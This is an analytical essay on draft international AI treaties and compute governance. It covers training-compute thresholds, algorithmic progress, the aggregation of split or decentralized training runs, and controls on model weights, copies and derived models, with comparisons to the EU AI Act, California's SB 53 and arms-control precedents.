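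Before the run began, Brazil would have to report it to the agreement's technical body, with all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff could read the code and data at the university or through a secure system. Their access would have to be supervised and logged because training data may include medical records, trade secrets or classified material. If the university did not provide enough access, the technical body could refuse permission for the run.

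Inspectors representing the United States and China would then visit the data center to check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors would have to give written approval before training began, and either could refuse or ask for changes. The technical body would also approve in advance small adjustments that the university could make during training, as long as it reported them.

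While the model trained, the technical body could monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, as well as the finished model. If tests of the checkpoints revealed an unexpected ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, the technical body could order the university to pause until the body judged that continuing was safe. It could also pause similar runs elsewhere.

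If the university had started without permission, Brazil would have to report and stop the run as soon as it found out. The draft presumes that unauthorized development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the university intended.

The technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other activities that its director considers safe. It could allow some of these runs to exceed even 10^24 FLOP. But the United States and China could each veto an exemption.

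Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly because hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. They add that models trained with about this much computation have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring them would help the technical body notice if someone had found a more efficient training method despite the research limits.

But the procedure would be slow. A laboratory with 64 H100s could in principle finish a run of 10^22 FLOP every two days, and inspectors from two rival governments would have to approve each one. Either government could also delay a competitor's harmless project. Article IV of the draft sets no deadline for a decision and provides no appeal against a refusal, and a workable treaty would probably need both.

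### How thresholds lose force

Researchers call the fall in the computation needed for a given ability algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data. If the amount falls by the same factor every year, the time until a smaller run is enough is:

years = log(old FLOP ÷ new FLOP) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). A model as capable as one the MIRI draft bans today could then be trained with too little computation even to be monitored. At the sixfold yearly rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), this would take about 2.6 years.

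Nobody knows very precisely how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. Researchers often estimate the rate by choosing a score on a test, finding the models that reached it with the least computation, and measuring how quickly that amount fell. Developers often keep training compute secret, and tests become too easy after a few years, so each trend may depend on only a handful of models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collected estimates for pre-training that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, in February 2026, was tenfold a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

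Other researchers have used different methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a figure of about threefold, based on the falling price of running openly available models after allowing for cheaper hardware. This measures the efficiency of running models more directly than the efficiency of training them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports about 3.5-fold, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, but it estimates the effect of extra computation from only two families of models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a much higher figure by assigning subjective weights to the trends at different levels of ability.

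| Estimate | Yearly fall in required computation | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 3.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.1 |

The difference matters for any threshold, including the one in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues set their ban slightly below the scale of strong models from August 2025, partly to leave a buffer. Even at a threefold yearly rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026, sixteen months later, would be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025. That is roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which the draft was meant to keep out of reach. At Ho's tenfold rate, the run would be equivalent to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

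These calculations assume that small runs benefit as much as large ones, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Ho's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few good methods at ever larger scales, rather than from inventing many new ones.

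If so, a cap on training would also slow algorithmic progress, and its thresholds would last longer than past trends suggest. But I would not give this result too much weight in setting a treaty limit, because its experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the runs that a treaty would regulate. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks the reason is probably better data. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

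One remedy is to lower the thresholds regularly. Miotti's treaty requires a review at least once a year, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

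Lower thresholds work only while inspectors can find the hardware. To keep the same protection while the required computation falls threefold a year, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to find people who own as few as two gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

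This is why they propose limiting research as well as training. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, which would leave no time to adjust a threshold. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required computation 7.2-fold, as much as about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, and a FLOP limit would then be of little use.

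### Is computation a good proxy for danger?

Even at a given time, more training computation doesn't always produce a more capable model. xAI used more data to pre-train Grok 4 than any developer had before, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 itself took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Reasoning models further weaken the connection between training computation and capability because they do more computation when they answer a question.

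Capability is also different from danger. Epoch AI lists the video generators Sora and Veo 2 among models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but found no publicly disclosed biology model of that size. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might therefore fall well below the EU threshold, which some video generators exceed.

Heim and Koessler reply that computation only has to serve as an "initial filter", and Scholefield and colleagues adopt the same position. Regulators use it to choose which models to examine, then examine those models to determine whether they are dangerous. The alternatives are also difficult to use. For example, there is no standard measure of the quality of training data, and the number of parameters is harder to monitor than computation.

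This is a good defense of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the EU law, under which the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold loses some time and has to do some paperwork. It doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, which nobody would examine. It is also a weaker defense of the bans in the MIRI draft and Miotti's treaty, where the FLOP count usually determines whether a training run is allowed. Scher and colleagues defend their ban differently. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think a mistake could be fatal to everyone, so they would rather forbid many safe models than permit one dangerous model.

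### Should an international laboratory be exempt?

Several proposals would let one institution train models with more computation than anyone else may use. In a companion paper to their treaty, Miotti and Wasil suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium that could train models above 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge's proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25.

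Supporters expect such a laboratory to study how to control powerful AI, which may be difficult without building it. It could also give states a reason to join by sharing the benefits among members. Akash Wasil and others add that it might attract technical experts to the institutions that oversee the agreement.

Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an internationally owned laboratory. If a cap exists because nobody knows how to control a more powerful model, international ownership doesn't make that model any safer. A laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI would also be a tempting target for spies and for any government that hoped to take it over.

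The agency in Miotti's treaty would research highly powerful AI systems and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the treaty contains no explicit exemption from the cap, so it is unclear whether the agency could train the models it would want to study. The MIRI draft does not exempt any laboratory either, although Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions.

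Exempting a single cautious laboratory makes sense if the main problem is that competing companies and countries cut corners, because it would remove much of the pressure to do so. It wouldn't help if the models are uncontrollable, since that laboratory would then lose control of them instead.

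## Adding up computation that has been split

A limit on training runs works only if the treaty defines what counts as a single run. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a developer who splits training into two parts of 6 × 10^23 FLOP breaks the rule only if the parts count as one run. An aggregation rule settles such cases by specifying which chips, sites, runs or firms to add together.

A numerical limit gives people a reason to split what it measures into smaller amounts. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid attention deposit $9,000 at a time. Banks therefore have to add up the cash a customer brings in on the same day, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime even if the money was earned honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could do the same with computation by spreading a training run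 over several cloud companies and keeping each company's share below its reporting threshold.

A developer can split computation in four ways. It can spread a run over several sites. It can spread the work over time, for example by training a model in March and again in September. It can share the work with other firms, perhaps in other countries. Or it can split the work by stage, for example by using one model to generate training data for another, or by fine-tuning a model many times and making a small change each time.

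A treaty would need to add up the parts of a training run even if nobody cheated, because developers may split runs for reasons other than evasion. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that would draw 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first.

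Spreading an illegal training run over ten sites makes it harder to find but doesn't make it legal, because the chips are still training one model. Dividing the work over time or by stage can make it legal if each part counts as a separate run. Sharing the work among firms can make the run legal or only harder to find. It may also mean that no single firm or government knows the total.

### Ten clusters of 16 chips

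The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues chose its limit of 16 unmonitored H100s to support that ban. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips use 8-bit numbers and average half of their peak speed.

An H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them at half speed perform about 1.58 × 10^16. The time to reach the ban is:

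10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 per second) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

Few developers would wait that long for a model. But ten such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would need only 73 days, and each is within the size limit. The limit on clusters therefore protects the limit on training only if the treaty counts linked clusters as one. If it does, the ten clusters form a single cluster of 160 H100s, and the owner has to declare them all.

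### What decentralized training has achieved

It is optimistic to assume that computation can be split without loss, because chips in different places communicate slowly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company connecting its own data centers from a community of volunteers and small firms training a model over the internet, which is harder. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses a simple calculation to show that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over typical home connections would take 5,000 years if the computers exchanged all their results at every step.

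Researchers have found ways to train a model across several sites with much less communication between them. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their results. This works somewhat less well than ordinary training. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect on the model as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of about six. On the same trend, ten clusters would need about 1.6 times as much computation, so the run in the example would take nearly four months instead of 73 days. The extra computation makes evasion more expensive, but the run would still take far less than the two years it would need on one cluster.

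By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the computation behind Grok 4. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, but only to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, names Covenant-72B as the largest published run that used the leading low-communication method. It has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly half the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban and 48 times the level above which the draft requires approval.

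These runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models overall. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would have to gather an enormous number of chips. The largest active network it found was about 300 times slower than a leading data center.

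Epoch AI uses two older networks to judge how much current ones could grow. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy a data center able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that current networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

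This forecast is much more reassuring for a treaty that limits only the very largest models than for one with low limits. If the twentyfold trend continued from Covenant-72B, decentralized runs would pass 10^24 FLOP after about three months and 10^25 after about a year. The forecast also depends on how many chips volunteers and small companies would contribute, but a government that wanted to break a treaty could use its own chips.

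### Which chips the MIRI draft counts together

Location is the easiest to apply of the MIRI draft's three tests for counting chips as one cluster. The draft's example is three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, which an inspector can check by walking through it. But the draft doesn't define what counts as one place, so it is unclear whether two neighboring buildings on a campus would.

The draft's test for fast links, which applies above 25 gigabits per second in total, covers ordinary training across several data centers but not the low-communication methods. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed, about 1/400 of the draft's threshold.

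The clause on chips networked "to perform workloads together" covers the ten clusters in the example, however far apart they are and however slow their connections. Proving that they work together is difficult, because an inspector who found one cluster would see 16 chips, a legal number, and would need records or a witness to show that the other nine were working on the same model. The draft also leaves unclear whether clusters A, B and C count as one cluster if A works with B on one project and B works with C on another.

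The draft's memory limit partly makes up for this, because each site's copy of the model has to fit in that site's memory. Article II of another MIRI version of the treaty, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same three tests but no memory limit. Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes that limiting a cluster's computing capacity is not enough and also recommends memory limits and chip registries.

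Article V of the draft includes a rule similar to the law against splitting deposits. States may not break up, hide or reassign chips to keep them from counting as a covered cluster. Small groups of chips may stay outside declared facilities only if their owners do not link them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training.

A ban on breaking up clusters would not affect a buyer who kept ten groups of chips apart from the start, so the clause on joint workloads is still necessary. The ban also depends partly on motive. A university might move half of its 24 H100s to another campus because the first building is short of power, which would look the same as an attempt to escape monitoring. Requiring the owner to report such a move in advance would help, and the draft already requires 14 days' notice for transfers of AI chips.

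### Training in several stages

The MIRI draft is weaker on computation that is split over time. Its definition of a training run includes repeated rounds of self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, and large searches that train many versions of a model to find the best settings, so a developer could not easily present each round or version as a separate run. But neither the definitions nor Article IV, which sets the training limits, contains a rule for adding the computation used in one finished run to that used in the next.

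Suppose a developer trains a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then does five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 each. The total is 1.35 × 10^24, yet no single run exceeds its limit. Inspectors could still stop this, because every run above 10^22 needs their approval. Runs below 10^22 need no approval, and a hundred of them, one after another on the same model, would add up to as much as 10^24. This would take two years on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, so the hardware limit provides some protection. A simpler solution would be to add a sentence applying the thresholds to all the training a model has received.

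The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk already applies to the cumulative computation used to train a model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes the computation for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, as long as the purpose is to improve the model before deployment. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^24 for generating synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning would reach a total of 1.1 × 10^25 and have to notify the Commission.

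The MIRI draft doesn't count the computation used to generate training data toward any training threshold, because a model that writes training examples for another model is doing inference. This omission matters more as developers rely more on generated data.

Under the EU rules, a company that modifies another company's model may become responsible for the result as a new model. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission decides case by case whether the change is significant enough, and generally presumes it is if the modification took more than one third of the original model's training computation. Companies that cannot know or estimate the original figure instead compare their own computation with a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. By the figures in artificialintelligenceact.eu's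 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, that third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

A relative test allows large additions to large models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original computation is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could add 10^25 FLOP of training without triggering the presumption, even though a new model trained with slightly more than that would be presumed to pose systemic risk. The test can also miss additions split among several companies. If four in a row each added 30 percent of the original amount, the final model would have received 2.2 times as much training as the first, though no company would have added a third. The Commission could still find that one of them had made a significant change. Its guidelines aren't binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can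 interpret the Act authoritatively.

California counts computation more strictly. Its SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification. The statute refers to changes that a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model", but doesn't require that the developer built that model. On a literal reading, a startup that materially changes another company's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, has a frontier model of its own, even if it contributed a tiny share of the computation. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with high revenue, so most startups would not face them.

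| | MIRI draft | EU AI Act and guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites | Adds chips that share a location, a fast link or a workload | Counts computation per model, wherever it happens | Counts computation per model, wherever it happens |
| Successive runs | No rule for adding them | Adds them | Adds them |
| Several firms | Adds chips whoever owns them | Presumes a new responsible company above one third | Appears to add earlier training by others |
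| Generated data | Does not count it | Counts it if meant to improve the model | Does not mention it |

### Group explosions and chemical plants

American and Soviet negotiators wrote an aggregation rule for nuclear explosions. Their 1974 treaty limited weapons tests to 150 kilotons but left out peaceful explosions, which the Soviet Union wanted to use for digging canals. Digging a canal this way requires firing a row of charges almost at once. Soviet engineers had tried this in 1971 with three charges of 15 kilotons each. The seismic waves from a large row would overlap when measured from far away, so other countries could not tell whether one of the explosions was an oversized weapons test.

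Under the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, explosions counted as a group if each followed the previous one within five seconds and straight lines of no more than 40 kilometers each could connect all the sites. Each explosion had to stay within 150 kilotons, and the group within 1,500. If the group's total yield was above 150 kilotons, the other country could send observers to measure each explosion separately.

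An AI treaty could copy how the 1976 treaty dealt with chains, which the MIRI draft leaves unclear, and how it exchanged a larger total for closer inspection. The tests of timing and distance would transfer less well. They made sense for explosions because they determined whether seismic waves would overlap, but clusters on different continents can train the same model, and no instrument detects cooperation as a seismometer detects an explosion. The 1976 treaty's group rule is also unproven, because the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after both countries had stopped carrying out peaceful explosions.

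The Chemical Weapons Convention adds up chemical quantities only within a site, and for some chemicals only within a single plant. For many Schedule 2 chemicals, a company has to declare a site if any one plant there handled more than a tonne in a year. Two neighboring plants that each handled 900 kilograms would stay below the threshold. For unlisted organic chemicals, the convention adds up the output of the whole site and requires a declaration above 200 tonnes. A site means plants in one place under one operational control, so a company with factories in two towns has two sites, and two companies in the same industrial park have separate sites.

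These gaps do little harm because the thresholds only guide inspectors, whereas a gap in the MIRI draft's aggregation rule also leaves a gap in its ban. A computation limit could borrow the convention's rule for Schedule 2 chemicals, which bases the duty to declare on the previous three years as well as plans for the next one. A company therefore can't escape the duty by pausing production for a year.

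### The cost of counting too much

Broad rules catch more evasion, but they also add together the chips of groups that have nothing to do with each other. Three university laboratories in one building might each own eight H100s, one for climate models, one for protein research and one for teaching. Under the MIRI draft's location test, the 24 chips would count as one covered cluster, and the university would have to declare it or move some of the chips.

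The clause on joint workloads could reach even further, because it isn't limited to training. Folding@home's volunteers use ordinary graphics cards, which the draft may treat as AI chips because people can repurpose them for AI. If it does, the draft, taken literally, would require the volunteers to move their home computers into monitored facilities. The clause would also affect hospitals that train a shared model to read scans while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. If five hospitals did this with four H100s each, their 20 chips would form a covered cluster, and each hospital would need to be a declared facility. Limiting the clause to training would solve the problem for Folding@home, but the hospitals would still need an exemption. The draft allows one for medical technology in its rules on training runs but not in its rules on clusters.

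Monitoring many small sites is expensive too. Scher and Thiergart point out that a project with 100,000 H100s could split them among 20 data centers with 5,000 each, so inspectors would have to monitor much smaller sites than if such projects stayed in one place. Most sites that small would be doing ordinary commercial work.

It is also hard to decide how much computation to count for generated data. A billion chatbot answers of about 500 word fragments each, from a model with 100 billion weights, take about 10^23 FLOP. If the company later trains a new model on some of those conversations, a very broad rule would add all of that computation to the new model's total, even though the company produced the answers for its customers. The EU avoids this by focusing on the purpose of the computation, but that gives companies a reason to describe their data generation as customer service.

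A treaty could reduce these problems by combining a broad reporting rule with a narrower ban. Owners of linked or neighboring chips would have to report them, and could then show that the chips were doing unrelated work. The ban would apply to the total computation that went into one model, whoever carried it out. Each developer would pass on a record of that computation with the weights, and anyone who trained the model further would add to the record. If universities in Brazil and India each contributed 6 × 10^21 FLOP to the same model, both would have to report the full 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

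The records would be only as reliable as the developers who kept them, so inspectors would need to compare them with chip registers and data center logs. A record attached to a model's weights would also not cover a new model trained on the old one's outputs, because the new model can gain many of the same abilities without containing any of the original weights.

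## Regulating trained model weights, their copies and derivatives

A rule on weights would cover the finished model, regardless of who trained it or how. Anyone who holds the weights can use the model without repeating the training. The weights are also the hardest part of the system to reproduce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American export rule, notes that model designs and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering. Training new weights for an advanced model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips and several months.

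None of the main draft treaties relies mainly on controlling weights. Miotti's comes closest, because it would prohibit possessing or transferring systems above its limit as well as developing them. One likely reason the other drafts put less emphasis on weights is that weights are easy to copy.

### Copying and deletion

A fast portable drive or a 10-gigabit internet connection can copy the two-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model in about half an hour. The copy works as well as the original, and nothing goes missing from the owner's inventory. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its first LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

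Deletion is the hardest duty to verify. An inspector can watch a company shred a drive but can't tell from the drive whether someone copied the weights first. Regulators have still ordered it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The order relied largely on the company's own confirmation that it had complied, backed by the threat of penalties. Under a treaty, governments would be harder to penalize than companies and would have more reason to keep a copy.

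A government that kept a copy of a deleted model on one drive could restore it in an afternoon if it also had chips that inspectors weren't monitoring. A ban on possessing certain weights therefore still depends on chip registers and data center inspections.

### What a weights rule could require

A treaty could start with a register of models above some size or level of ability. Each entry would include the developer's name, the places that hold the weights, and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. Identical files have identical hashes, so inspectors could check that a data center holds the registered model without taking a copy. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so inspectors could use the register to identify only exact copies.

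Security standards would aim to prevent the first theft of a model's weights, after which most other controls fail. Sella Nevo and others at RAND (2024) described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Checking compliance with such standards would take extra work, because Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification do not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity.

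Scher and Thiergart think a promising approach is to keep weights from leaving a data center and watch that data center closely, so that inspectors could monitor every copy in use. Limiting outgoing traffic would help keep the weights inside. At 1 megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take six months to leave, while the same connection could still carry about 60 recipe-length answers a second. A large commercial service needs a much faster connection, which would also let a thief copy the weights out faster.

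Inspectors who test a model also need to know that it is the one people use. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the tested and deployed weights match by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. They warn, however, that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

A treaty could also control transfers of weights and limit their publication. In January 2025 the United States wrote detailed rules on transfers but left publication unrestricted. It abandoned the rules four months later.

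### The American export control on weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added model weights to its control list under the number 4E091. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward the total.

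Exporting these weights to any country required a license, and the agency would normally refuse one for most countries. Companies based in 18 other places, mostly close allies, could receive the weights without a license if they met security conditions. The rule also applied to closed models trained abroad on advanced chips covered by American export law.

The control restricted who could hold the weights, not who could use the model. A Brazilian company could pay to send questions to a covered model in Virginia, but it probably would not get permission to hold the weights. The agency also warned cloud companies that a foreign firm's American subsidiary could rent their chips to train a covered model, then send the weights to its parent.

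Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that for the time being the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. A developer could therefore publish weights worldwide without a license, but needed one to send unpublished weights to a customer in Brazil.

The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open one. The agency reasoned that nobody would divert a weaker model when a stronger one was free. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this exemption only expands, because each better open model frees more closed models from control. That is true, but it follows from the agency's reasoning, which seems sound for general ability. A more serious weakness is that the comparison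 relied on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and a closed model could score below an open one yet be better at designing pathogens.

A closed model derived from an open one stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The control entry and the law firm Perkins Coie give the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25, but the agency's explanation gives it as 2 × 10^25.) Suppose the best open model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A company could train it for another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, and export the result without a license. If the company added 3 × 10^25, it would need a license.

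Companies never had to comply with any of this. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the whole rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct. The department's complaints were mostly about the ranking of countries and the burden on companies, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether a control on weights could work.

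The department promised a replacement. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing power restricts access to chips, not transfers of weights. The closest current policy on finished models is a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, under an order that Trump signed in June 2026. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the review exempts open-weight models, though officials told AI companies in August that they were considering including them.

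### When a copy becomes a new model

Suppose a developer trains a closed model with a trillion weights on 33 trillion word fragments, which takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and other people then make new models from it. A treaty that restricts the original has to specify which of these derivatives it also restricts.

An exact copy of a model's weights is easy to identify because it has the same hash as the original. A compressed copy is nearly as easy to identify in principle, but its hash is different. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, for example, shrinks a two-terabyte file to half a terabyte, usually with a small loss of quality. In January 2024 a compressed model called Miqu appeared online, and users argued about where it came from until the head of Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. He added that Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2, so Miqu was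 a compressed copy of a Llama 2 derivative.

Light fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly but can remove its safeguards. Whoever fine-tunes the model might distribute only an "adapter", a file of adjustments that is often less than 1 percent of the model's size. The adapter is useless without the original weights, so a rule would have to cover the combination of the two.

Merging blends the weights of two models with the same structure, for example by averaging them. For a trillion weights, this takes about 3 × 10^12 operations, or a few thousandths of a second of arithmetic on an H100. Merging involves no training, so a threshold based on training computation leaves unclear how to count the result. If each original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, adding them gives 1.2 × 10^26, but if both came from the same base model, that sum counts the base model's training twice. *Beyond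 Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites related ways to stay below a compute threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or expanding a smaller one.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The two may have entirely different structures.

| Case | What the new file contains | Treatment under 4E091 if the original was controlled |
|---|---|---|
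| Exact copy | The original weights | Controlled |
| Compressed copy | Rounded versions of the weights | Controlled, since compression does not reduce past training |
| Light fine-tune | Slightly changed weights | Controlled, since later training adds to the total |
| Merge | A blend of two sets of weights | Probably controlled, but the rule does not mention merging |
| Distilled model | New weights | Depends on the share of training that used the original's outputs |

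The American rule was unusually precise about distillation. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the computation spent generating that data counted toward the total. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the computation spent training it counted too. For example, if a startup trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and a fifth of this training uses answers from the closed model in the example above, the total rises to at least 2.05 × 10^26 FLOP and the new model becomes subject to control. If only 9 percent of the training had used those answers, the total would have stayed at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

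This is a sharp jump for a difference that outsiders could hardly measure. The clause also ignored already-published generated data, so posting the answers online would have excluded them from the count. Some cutoff is necessary, though, because the web now contains so much AI-generated text that almost every new model learns a little from older ones.

A workable treaty could treat exact and compressed copies of a model as the same model, and apply the rules for the most restricted parent model to fine-tuned and merged models. It could treat a distilled model as a new model, whose developer must declare which model it was distilled from and submit the new one for testing. Automatically applying the original model's rules to it would be too broad, since a company might distill a powerful model into a small one that only sorts customer complaints.

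### Copyright and licenses

Copyright law's concept of derivative works fits weights poorly. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may have no copyright protection, because an automated process sets their values. Ordinary program files, by contrast, come from code that people wrote. If weights are not protected, a developer's license would depend mainly on contract law, and someone who downloads a leaked copy has usually not agreed to any contract.

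*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats weights as a copy or derivative of the training data, a fine-tuned model as a new derivative of both the base model and the tuning data, and the model's outputs as derivatives too. On this view, a chain of ownership could extend to models distilled from those outputs. American law does not settle whether weights are copies. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed, which could include weights that reliably reproduce the work. These arguments concern whose work the weights contain. A treaty would need its own definition of a derivative, because it would be concerned with what the model can do.

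Some private licenses are a better starting point. Google's terms for its early Gemma models define "model derivatives" to include both modified versions of Gemma and models trained on its outputs to perform similarly. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on its outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must start with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which imposes almost no conditions, and expressly allowed distillation. A treaty could borrow Google's definition, but governments would have to enforce it against people who never accepted a license.

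### Tracing where a model came from

However an agreement defines a derivative, inspectors would need a way to recognize one whose owner denies its origin. If they can examine both sets of weights, current methods work quite well. Sally Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, tested whether pairs of models had started from the same random weights, a sign that one might derive from the other. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, and the tests still worked after extensive fine-tuning. A second test also withstood deliberate attempts to disguise the weights, but it has no exact error rate.

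Tests that use only a model's answers are less reliable. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena checked whether a suspect model's answers resembled those of its supposed parent more than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the models they flagged were derivatives, and they found 80 to 90 percent of all derivatives. These results would justify an inspection but not an accusation. If violations were rarer than derivatives were in the researchers' collection, a larger share of the flagged models would be false positives. The largest model they tested also had only 4 billion weights.

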